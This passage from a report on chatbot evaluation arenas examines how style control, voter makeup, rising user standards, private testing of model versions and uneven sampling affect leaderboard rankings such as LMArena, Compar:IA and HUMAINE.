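In the 2024 data, γ was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A typical difference in length was worth about 43 points on the rating scale, compared with 3 to 5 points for each of the others. If model A beats model B in 60 percent of battles, it has a 70-point lead. If its answers are also usually longer by the typical amount, length accounts for 43 of those points, and A leads by 27 in the adjusted ratings. A should then win 54 percent of battles when the answers are equally long.

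The program can separate the effect of length from A's strength because the difference in length between A's answer and its opponent's varies. Sometimes A's answer is much longer and sometimes it is shorter, and γ depends on whether A wins more often when its answer is longer. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, the program could not separate the two.

Style control moved several prominent models, as these overall ranks from August 2024 show:

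| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first throughout. On a separate leaderboard for hard requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to joint first and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

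LMSYS acknowledged a weakness in the adjustment. When someone asks for help with a reasoning problem, a model that writes out its steps gives a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. The program's data show only that longer answers win, so it attributes some of the benefit of good reasoning to length.

### Tone and other corrections

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone and emoji. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, regardless of how cheerful the subject was. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent.

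Very negative answers beat negative ones 65 percent of the time and did slightly better than neutral ones. Arena suggests this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants the model to be rude.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of tone, because different models also write in different tones, and a cheerful model may win for other reasons. When the program also accounted for the models, length and formatting, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick still fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

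The coefficient for emoji was almost exactly zero. Fradkin and colleagues' results suggest this could be because some users like emoji and others dislike them, and their preferences nearly cancel out.

Arena now seems to apply style control to its text leaderboard by default. In August 2025, Arena announced that its search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style seemed to affect votes on search answers differently. Arena would have had little reason to announce this unless other leaderboards used style control by default. The public text ratings are therefore probably already adjusted for length and formatting, but it is less clear whether they are also adjusted for tone.

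Since May 2026, the text ratings have included two other corrections, both for battles that start partway through a one-model chat. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena doesn't explain the second effect, but it might come from a preference for a consistent style. In the mostly ordinary battles that Fradkin and colleagues studied, position made almost no difference.

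### Votes on the French arena

The French government runs its own arena, Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French-language conversations there. They measured only the text on the screen when the user voted, because 11 percent of the conversations had continued afterwards. Their main analysis of formatting covers 116 models.

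The researchers measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. The simplest measure of variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, but it falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat. So they calculated this ratio within a 50-word window, moved the window through the answer and took the average, which was almost unrelated to the answer's length.

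The table shows how much the odds of winning changed when the two answers differed by one standard deviation. All figures account for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Measured alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
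| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

These effects change the chance of winning by only a few percentage points. Between otherwise evenly matched models, 16.8 percent higher odds raise it from 50 to 54 percent, and 11 percent higher odds raise it to just under 53 percent.

Most of the formatting figures shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more lists, headers and bold text, so an estimate for one feature alone includes some of the effect of the others. LMSYS found the same thing in 2024, when the coefficient for lists dropped from 0.111 to 0.031 after it added length to the formula. In the French data, the effect of lists is no longer distinguishable from zero in the last column. Zilinskas and colleagues consider the results for bold text and vocabulary variety the two most stable findings.

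The French and Arena figures for length aren't comparable, although length seems to matter less in France. The two studies scale length differently, and the French one also includes the simple ratio of distinct words to total words. That ratio falls as answers get longer, so it absorbs part of the effect of length. The effect was also larger among shorter answers, where a length difference of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 45 percent, compared with 6 percent among longer ones.

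Vocabulary variety was still linked to winning when the researchers used another measure of variety, ignored common function words such as articles, or left out capitalised words to exclude names. They avoid calling this a richer vocabulary because an answer may also use more varied words when it gives more specific detail.

Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. In the analysis of formatting alone, it raised the odds of winning by 30 percent when the user voted after one request, but by 7 percent after two or more. When the analysis also included length and language, the figures were 16 and 3 percent. The effect of vocabulary variety barely changed, from 16 to 14 percent.

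One possible explanation is that bold text helps people judge an answer when they have little other evidence. After a few exchanges, they have seen how well each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different requests or have found the first answers hard to tell apart. The difference barely changed when Zilinskas and colleagues allowed the effects to vary by subject, but they could not rule out other explanations.

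The effect of formatting also depends on the task. Code blocks helped when people asked for code and hurt slightly when they asked for a piece of writing. Bold text helped in explanations, summaries and advice, but had no clear benefit in translations, which usually don't need emphasis. These results are rough because the researchers sorted the requests by keywords and could not classify about a third of them.

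### Do adjusted rankings track capability better?

Adjusting for all of the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models in the French ranking by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Compar:IA's leaderboard applies style control by default. On July 27, 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Independent evidence is still needed to judge whether the adjusted order is more accurate, even though many people would find it more believable because they already expect GPT-5.3 to be better.

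Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means that two lists put the models in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models compared | No adjustment | Formatting only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
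| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with all seven benchmarks than the unadjusted ranking did. If presentation mainly distorted the votes, removing its influence should have increased the agreement. The differences are small enough to be chance, and the seven results are not independent, since many of the same models appear in several of them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the adjustment makes the ranking worse, but it also doesn't support the idea that the adjusted ranking measures capability better.

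The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had no matching entry for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it cannot be used to check whether their large moves were in the right direction. Agreement with Arena's text ranking rose slightly after the formatting adjustment, from 0.79 to 0.80, and it also rose in three other comparisons with Arena. Those differences could also be chance, and because Arena's rankings are also based on votes, they may reflect the same tastes in presentation.

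### Bias or part of a good answer

The link between presentation and winning has two possible explanations. Bold text and extra length may impress voters whatever the answer says. A model could then gain votes without becoming more useful, and style control would remove that unfair advantage. Better models may also organise and explain things better. Voters would then be right to prefer their answers, and style control would take away credit the models have earned.

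Arena leans towards the view that style is a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. In July 2026 it wrote that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," because communicating well is an essential part of chat. The company worries more about polished answers that hide errors, and it designed its factuality leaderboard to measure those errors directly.

Some evidence suggests that presentation and capability go together. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, models with higher benchmark scores had more appeal, but the link shrank by about half after accounting for presentation and accuracy. Part of capable models' advantage therefore seems to come from more accurate and better-presented answers. Because the analysis added both factors at once, it doesn't show how much is due to presentation alone. In the French data, models that format more also tend to have higher ratings, but both interpretations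 predict that.

Finding out whether formatting itself changes votes would take an experiment that varies the formatting and keeps the content fixed. Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't be enough, because each answer's formatting comes from the same model as its content. An arena could make two versions of a single answer, one with bold text and headers and one in plain paragraphs, and show each voter one of them at random against the same opponent. If the formatted version won more often, the formatting itself would be changing votes, but if both won equally often, the observed link would have to come from something else about answers that contain bold text. Zilinskas and colleagues predict that the difference would be larger in short conversations if bold text works by guiding readers to the main points.

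Even a clear effect of formatting on votes would not prove that voters are biased, because bold text might make an answer easier to use. A review of 103 studies of teaching materials found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned. To tell whether formatting helps voters in the same way, the experiment would also have to test them, for example by asking questions about the answer or planting an error to see whether formatting makes them more likely to miss it.

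Length is harder to test in this way, because tripling the length of an answer also changes what it says. Padding an answer with repetition would show whether people reward length for its own sake, but not whether they are right to prefer the longer answers that models usually write.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. None of the research posts Arena lists from November 2025 to November 2026 announces such a trial.

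## Who votes, on which prompts, and how their standards change

Since an arena rating depends on who visits and what they ask, it can move even if the model stays the same.

### The voters

Voting is voluntary, and Arena's public voting records identify voters only by a scrambled form of their network address. In 2024, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. By then, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

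A few people vote much more often than others. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the busiest 1 percent of addresses cast 22 percent of 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. An address only roughly identifies a person, because people in an office may share one and a commuter may use several.

English accounted for 77 percent of conversations in early 2024 and slightly more than half by mid-2025. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena for models that search the web, where 58 percent of requests were in English, 12 percent in Russian and 7 percent in Chinese.

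### What they ask

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports these shares for requests from late May to late July 2025. A request can belong to several categories.

| Kind of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Hard | 37% |
| Coding | 26% |
| Following detailed instructions | 21% |
| More than one turn | 18% |
| Long | 13% |
| Creative writing | 12% |
| Mathematics | 7% |

Jung and colleagues classified about 30 percent of the battles from April to July 2025 as programming and software. They infer that developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented among the voters. This seems likely, although beginners also ask chatbots to build websites.

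This mix affects the ranking. When Jung and colleagues ranked the models separately for 53 topics, the ranking for home maintenance nearly matched the overall one, with a rank correlation above 0.93, but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing, so the overall ranking is a poor guide for someone who wants a model mainly for spreadsheets. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

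Some requests hardly test the models. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 that contained only a greeting, such as "hi there", and users still picked a winner in 79 percent of those battles. Another 205 asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", which most models used to get wrong. These requests probably have little effect on the rankings. Dunlap, Lu and colleagues report in *How Many User Prompts are New?* that 2.1 percent of requests in 355,575 battles from 2024 were some version of "hi". Arena removes the duplicates before it calculates the rankings.

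Dunlap and colleagues also used software to score how similar requests were in meaning, and found that about 75 percent of each day's requests had no close match on any earlier day. Repeats became more common when a company released a model and people tried familiar trick questions on it. Many other repeats came from one person repeating a request on the same day to see how two different models would handle it.

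Around 30 percent of votes in the 2025 data came later in a session, when a new pair of models continues a conversation that other models began. Including these votes lowered the score of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so how long people's sessions last has some effect on the ratings. LMArena found that the Gemini models' scores fell less if another Gemini model had written the previous answer.

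### Hard and expert prompts

Arena also ranks models on hard requests alone. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the first such ranking. A language model checks each request against seven criteria, including domain knowledge, complexity and problem-solving. A request counts as hard if it meets at least six, as about 20 percent of requests did at the time.

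The rise from 20 percent to 37 percent by 2025 is partly due to a new labelling model. In Arena's tests, the old model identified 49 percent of the hard requests, and 77 percent of the requests it labelled hard were hard. The new model scored 60 and 79 percent. By these figures, the new model would label about a fifth more requests as hard even if people asked the same things, which would raise the share from 20 percent to 24 percent. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from changes in the requests themselves.

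Hard requests can separate models that perform similarly on other requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, did about as well as an early GPT-4 on English requests in general, but Li, Chiang and Dunlap found in *Hard Prompts* that it fell significantly in the ranking when they kept only the hard ones.

LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes a stricter category that Arena added in November 2025. A language model judges whether each request shows expert-style reasoning, and about 5.5 percent qualify. Nobody checks the voter's qualifications, so a student who pastes in a research-level problem also counts as an expert.

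In samples with equal numbers of votes, the scores of the top 30 models spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. The first model should therefore beat the thirtieth in 58 percent of battles across all prompts and 62 percent of battles on expert prompts.

Some pairs of models shift much more between general and expert requests. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 had 1,460 and 1,465 points on general requests, but 1,545 and 1,440 on expert ones, according to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*. Claude should therefore win about half of their general matchups and 65 percent of their expert ones. Expert ratings are less precise because so few requests qualify as expert. In November, the intervals for the top 30 models ranged from ±12 to ±36 points.

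A voter's expertise also matters. Showdown, a separate arena run by the company Scale, takes its contributors' job titles from their résumés. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 108,000 of its battles and found that profession affected which models people preferred, even after accounting for the topic. In 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than people in other jobs did.

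### Do voters agree with experts?

In the 2024 *Chatbot Arena* paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues took 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. Berkeley graduate students judged the answers again without knowing which models wrote them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The table shows how often the judgments matched.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Users and first expert | Users and second expert | The two experts |
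|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The researchers blamed most of the disagreement between the experts on requests with no single right answer. Users agreed with the experts somewhat less often than the experts agreed with each other, mainly because users made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

These percentages overstate how well the judgments matched, because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponents. Against Llama 2 13B, users favoured it 81 percent of the time and the first expert favoured it 89 percent of the time. Two people picking it at random at those rates would agree on about 75 percent of battles, slightly more than the 72.8 percent in the table, though ties make this calculation rough. In the GPT-3.5 battles, agreement with the second expert was 83 percent, clearly better than the roughly 71 percent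 expected by chance.

The check in *Search Arena* is easier to interpret. Three expert annotators judged 100 battles and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With so few battles, the true figure could easily be nine points higher or lower, but users were evidently not voting at random.

How bad 68 percent is depends on whether experts are right when they disagree with users. Miroyan and colleagues argue that they aren't necessarily, because only the person who wrote a request knows what they wanted. If someone asks for a short summary to read on the train, an expert may prefer a more thorough answer that the user had good reason to reject.

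That defence doesn't work for mathematics. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to 2,143 problems that have a definite solution. In 23 percent of these battles only one answer was correct, and users picked it 74 percent of the time. Their mistakes often involved complex formulas or precise calculations, such as taxes and discounts.

Random voting mistakes bring ratings closer together without changing their order. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B in 70 percent of battles, which would put it 147 points ahead if voters always recognised the better answer. If they recognise it only 80 percent of the time, A wins 62 percent of battles and leads by 85 points. Mistakes that many voters share are more serious. If most people miss the same kind of error, a model that often makes it will rank too high, and collecting more votes won't correct its rank.

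### A recruited sample

HUMAINE tries to choose its voters instead of relying on volunteers. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) compared 28 models using the preferences of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits paid participants for studies, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters. They have published the data.

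Participants came from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and earned £9 an hour. They chose their own topic, and each message they wrote went to two unnamed models. They had to send at least three messages before judging the models, and the median conversation had six turns. A language model checked for low-effort messages, such as single words, and issued warnings. Under 1.6 percent of participants received three warnings and had to leave.

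Each person then chose a winner or a tie, both overall and in four categories: task performance; communication style; smoothness of interaction; and trust, ethics and safety. The four categories came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated chatbots on 30 qualities. The researchers reduced the list because many of the ratings were so closely correlated that participants didn't seem to be distinguishing between, for example, effectiveness and reasoning.

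To calculate the ratings, they used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that includes ties:

> P(A wins) = e^d / Z
>
> P(tie) = ν / Z
>
> P(B wins) = e^(−d) / Z, where Z = e^d + e^(−d) + ν

Here d is A's advantage over B for a particular participant. It combines the difference in the models' general strength with adjustments for that person's age group, ethnicity and politics. The number ν measures how readily people declare a tie on that question. If two models are equally strong, a ν of 0.22 produces ties in 10 percent of comparisons, and a ν of 3.7 produces them in 65 percent.

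The final step weights the adjustments by each group's share of the population in US and UK census data. If people under 35 make up a third of the participants but only a quarter of adults, their preferences count for less. The weights cannot correct for traits that the study didn't measure. For example, a 70-year-old who takes paid online surveys may be more comfortable with computers than most people that age.

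These participants used the models differently from Arena's visitors. They sought information in 71.5 percent of their conversations, personal advice in 10.5 percent and technical assistance in only 2.4 percent. Health was the most common subject, followed by sports, technology, cooking and the creative arts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall in HUMAINE, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 came second, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Gemini 2.5 Pro also led a version of Arena's ranking from late 2025 that gave eight occupational fields equal weight, so its first place doesn't seem to depend on an audience of programmers.

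Age divided people more than ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Many of the models had similar scores, so a difference of a few places may reflect only a small difference in preference. But this applies to all three groupings, so it doesn't explain why age stands out.

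Older participants also declared more ties. The share of ties rose from 9.7 percent in the youngest group to 12.5 percent in the oldest on the overall question, and from 32 to 39 percent on task performance. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the qualities that distinguish models for younger people are less noticeable to older people.

The five questions differed greatly in how well they separated the models. Participants declared a tie in 10 percent of overall judgments, but in 65 percent of judgments about trust, ethics and safety. The models may be equally trustworthy, or conversations about topics such as football may not give people enough evidence to judge trustworthiness. To find out, a study would have to give participants conversations in which a model could behave badly, such as ones where the user asks for advice on a risky decision.

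Rankings also depended on which quality people judged, and a single vote for the better answer combines these qualities. Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on both communication and smoothness. Magistral Medium was second on smoothness, seventh on task performance and 12th on trust.

### Rising standards

People often complain that a chatbot has become worse. Sometimes its developer has changed it, but users may also have come to expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried to separate these explanations using old Arena votes on models that did not change, either because the developer had published a fixed, dated version or because the parameters were public. The 1,260,967 votes they used cover 2,231 pairs of such models from May 2023 to August 2024.

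They compared each pair only with itself at different times, using a simple formula:

> chance of a "both are bad" vote = a constant for the pair + β × months since May 2023

The constant absorbs how good the two models are, so β measures how verdicts on the same models changed. It came to 1.71 percentage points a month, when "both are bad" averaged 17.1 percent of votes. The rise appeared in every major subset they tried:

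| Votes included | Monthly rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| January to August 2024 | 1.91 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Easy English requests with one turn | 1.30 |
| Pairs observed for at least six months | 1.10 |
| Same address over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same address judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by date of arrival | 1.25 |

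Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5 percent to 23.3 percent. How fast the share rose is less certain than the direction, because 92 percent of the votes date from 2024 and the pairs with the longest records show a slower rise.

Votes from the same address became harsher over time, so the cause can't simply be that enthusiasts left and sceptics arrived. Newcomers were also stricter from their first recorded vote, which would make sense if they had already used better chatbots elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in the previous battle didn't make people harsher in the next one, so any effect of better models must build up more slowly.

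The most plausible rival explanation is that people's requests became harder. Accounting for language, subject and seven measures of difficulty barely reduced the trend, from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. But the records contain no text, and people may have asked harder questions in ways those measures miss. Chen and colleagues estimated that such unmeasured changes would have to influence votes about three to 36 times as strongly as the measured features to explain the whole trend, depending on how predictable individual votes were assumed to be. Unmeasured changes could therefore explain part of the rise more easily than all of it.

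The data also can't show whether voters demanded better answers or became better at noticing flaws. Nor do they prove that better models raised expectations, because the models on the site improved so steadily over time that their effect can't be separated from that of other changes over the same period.

Across the whole site, voters' rising standards roughly cancelled out the models' progress. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 percent against one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4 percent of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024.

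### Relative and absolute judgments

Choosing the better of two answers is a relative judgment, while voting "both are bad" is an absolute one, because the voter compares the answers with their own standard. If two answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10, a voter who accepts anything above 4 will choose the first. A year later, the same voter may demand at least a 7 and vote "both are bad", although the first answer is still better.

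The votes largely followed this pattern. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Its estimated change was 0.00 points a month, with an uncertainty of about two points either way over the full 7.4 months of data. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by around 14 points over the same period. The stronger model's share did fall during 2023, but there were few votes and few models then, so the evidence for stable relative judgments comes mainly from 2024.

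This is reassuring for rankings, which depend on which model beats which. The gaps between ratings are less secure, because extra ties shrink them, and Chen and colleagues counted "both are bad" as a tie when they calculated ratings. If 64 percent of votes are decisive and a model wins two thirds of them, it leads by about 75 points. If 14 percent of all votes then move from decisive to "both are bad", and the model still wins two thirds of the remaining decisive votes, its lead falls to about 58 points.

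Absolute judgments from different years are much harder to compare. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes to examine separately, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, so a company tracking user approval of only one of those 17 might have concluded that its model had deteriorated.

Unchanged models can also help correct the problem. For each of the 18, Chen and colleagues measured the monthly drift using only battles between other unchanged models, and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An arena could keep a few old models in circulation to make this correction, and publish scores with and without it. The corrected score would show whether a model had changed, and the uncorrected score would show whether people were still satisfied with it.

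## Private testing, uneven sampling and organised voting

A model can rise on the leaderboard even if the version its developer releases is no better. The developer may have tested many versions and picked the one with the luckiest score, or entered a version that the public can't get. Voters can also try to raise or lower a model's rank.

### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, but the leaderboard listed a chat version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. When users asked about it, the arena's operators said that Meta had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made that clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The operators published more than 2,000 battles for people to inspect, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and promised to update their rules.

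The experimental version's rating may have measured quite accurately how much voters liked it, but it provided little information about the model that readers could download. Readers would naturally assume the rating applied to the downloadable model.

### The best of many versions

Meta had been testing other versions too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covers about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. In a sample of battles collected from the site, the researchers found 27 unnamed Meta models in the month before Llama 4 came out, or 43 including the leaderboard for images. They also found ten from Google over three months, one from the small company Reka and none from universities. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the arena. They began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed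 to appear in few battles.

A developer saw the ratings of all its unnamed models, but the public saw ratings only for the models it released. The arena first responded to the paper by saying that this rule stops developers from reporting their highest test score. Willison found the response disappointing because it didn't address the paper's point that a developer can see the test scores before deciding which version to release.

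Even if all the versions are equally good, their ratings will differ because different people vote on different requests. If s is the standard error of each rating, the highest of several ratings will on average be too high by the amounts below. The calculation assumes errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Versions tested | Average excess of the highest rating | If s is 5 points | If s is 10 points |
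|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 11 | 22 |

Testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best score inflates the result. Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions, and going from 10 versions to 27 raises the expected best score by only about half a standard deviation.

Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255 votes in November 2026, which gave its score a standard error of about 5 points. With 1,000 votes, the standard error would be about 10 points. If ten equally good versions of a model each received 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring one would look about 15 points better than it is, which is the gap between first and fourth place on that month's leaderboard.

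Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by deliberately submitting the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different labels. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between, so a developer could gain a few places from noise alone by keeping the higher score. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't rebut the finding, which is about gains from noise. With intervals this wide, two identical models should differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

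Arena's better answer is that new votes gradually remove the effect of luck. Suppose a version wins the private contest with a rating 8 points too high after 4,000 votes. If Arena keeps those votes and collects 4,000 more after the release, the excess falls to about 4 points. After 36,000 more, it is below 1. The error is largest at launch, when a developer is also most likely to advertise the rank.

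### When the versions really differ

Developers usually test versions of a model that differ from one another. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. If the versions were equally good, a gap that large would appear only about 3 percent of the time, so some of the gap was probably real.

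Real differences make the total gain from testing larger but the false part of it smaller. Let t be the standard deviation of the versions' true strengths. The highest rating among ten versions will then be above the versions' average by about

> 1.54 × √(t² + s²)

and the share of this that comes from luck is s² / (t² + s²). If t is 20 points and s is 10, the winner's rating will be about 34 points above the average. Four fifths of that lead is real, and the other 7 points are luck. With equally good versions, all 15 points would have been luck.

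Much of the argument over the size of the effect comes from mixing the two parts. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that a simulated developer gained about 100 points by testing ten versions, and in another that it gained about 50 by testing 20. Arena objects in its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulated versions vary. It ran its own simulation with identical versions and found a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is close to the figure for chance alone in the table above. It is a fair estimate of the luck, but it leaves out whatever a developer gains by choosing among versions that differ.

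Arena considers it legitimate for a developer to raise its rating by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one voters prefer, since a benchmark is supposed to help people find the best model. This is persuasive if the version voters prefer is also the best for other purposes. But suppose ten versions are equally good at everything their buyers need, such as coding and translation, and differ only in how much arena voters like their style. Releasing the winner then raises the developer's rating without helping buyers. Later votes won't remove this gain, because the new voters like the style too.

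Testing more versions than a competitor can also affect how developers rank. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, one slightly stronger on average than the other. The weaker family could still rank higher if its developer tested many versions and the other developer submitted only one.

### Who was allowed to test

Singh and colleagues describe the testing of many versions as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that the rules had been public since March 1, 2024. The policy LMSYS (2024) published that day does explain how a developer can have an unreleased model tested under an anonymous label. But after the dispute, Arena promised to "explicitly state" that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear about this. A small laboratory could have known about private testing without realising that it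 could enter 27 models at once.

Arena also denied that it favoured large companies. It argued that large companies submit more models because they develop more, and that anyone may do the same if the site has room. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Those nine include models for images. The researchers counted four Cohere models on the main arena, all of which they had entered for their own experiments. Both counts are far below Meta's.

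### Unequal shares of battles and data

The site also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. In the researchers' sample, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI each peaked at 34 percent of a day's battles, compared with 22 percent for xAI, 18 percent for Meta and 3.3 percent for Reka. These numbers probably exaggerate the differences somewhat, because the sample had only about 5,800 battles over three months and picking each company's highest day favours days when its share was high by chance.

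Arena agrees that it shows some models more often, and says it does so to give visitors better answers. The policy LMArena (2025) issued on May 27, a month after the paper, gave each top-ten model three times the usual sampling weight. It gave each new model five times the usual weight until the model reached 3,000 votes.

When a model appears in more battles, its developer gets more of the public's requests to study. The extra battles do not in themselves raise the model's rating, because the calculation corrects for uneven sampling.

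A developer that hosts its own model receives every request the arena sends to that model. Developers whose models were hosted by another company had to rely on public data or ask the arena for a 20 percent sample. Testing more versions also brings in more requests. Cohere collected 5.9 percent of the arena's requests with one version running and 19.4 percent with three.

Based on the number of battles each company's models took part in, the researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the arena's data and Google 19.2 percent. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8 percent. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8 percent for open models and said the correct figure was 40.9 percent. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. The published paper gives 8.9 percent for models with fully open-source licences and 29.7 percent for other open-weight models, such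 as Llama. These add up to 38.6 percent, which is close to Arena's figure.

### Training on arena requests

To test how useful arena data is for training, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters the same amount of further training. Arena battles made up 0 percent of the training examples for the first copy, 30 percent for the second and 70 percent for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

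All three copies then answered the 500 requests in ArenaHard, a fixed test made from difficult arena requests. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B, a similar-sized model from Meta. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU.

| Share of arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
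| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's summary reports the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 percent as a "112 percent" improvement. Most of the gain came from the first 30 percent of arena data.

Arena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so the result is not direct evidence about the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings correlate at 98.6 percent with the arena's. But that correlation comes from models trained in many different ways, and it might be weaker for models trained specifically on arena data, especially since model judges tend to reward style.

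The MMLU scores barely changed, and the researchers conclude that the gains are specific to the arena. They may be right, but MMLU is a poor test of this because a model could become much better at answering people's requests without learning any more law or chemistry. A stronger test would use open-ended requests from people who don't visit the arena, such as the paid participants in HUMAINE. If the model trained on arena data also won there, the gains would extend beyond the arena.

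Past data is useful partly because people repeat themselves. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January, or 9 percent counting close paraphrases. Most requests are new, so a developer would gain more from learning what visitors tend to ask and like than from memorising answers.

### Models that stop appearing

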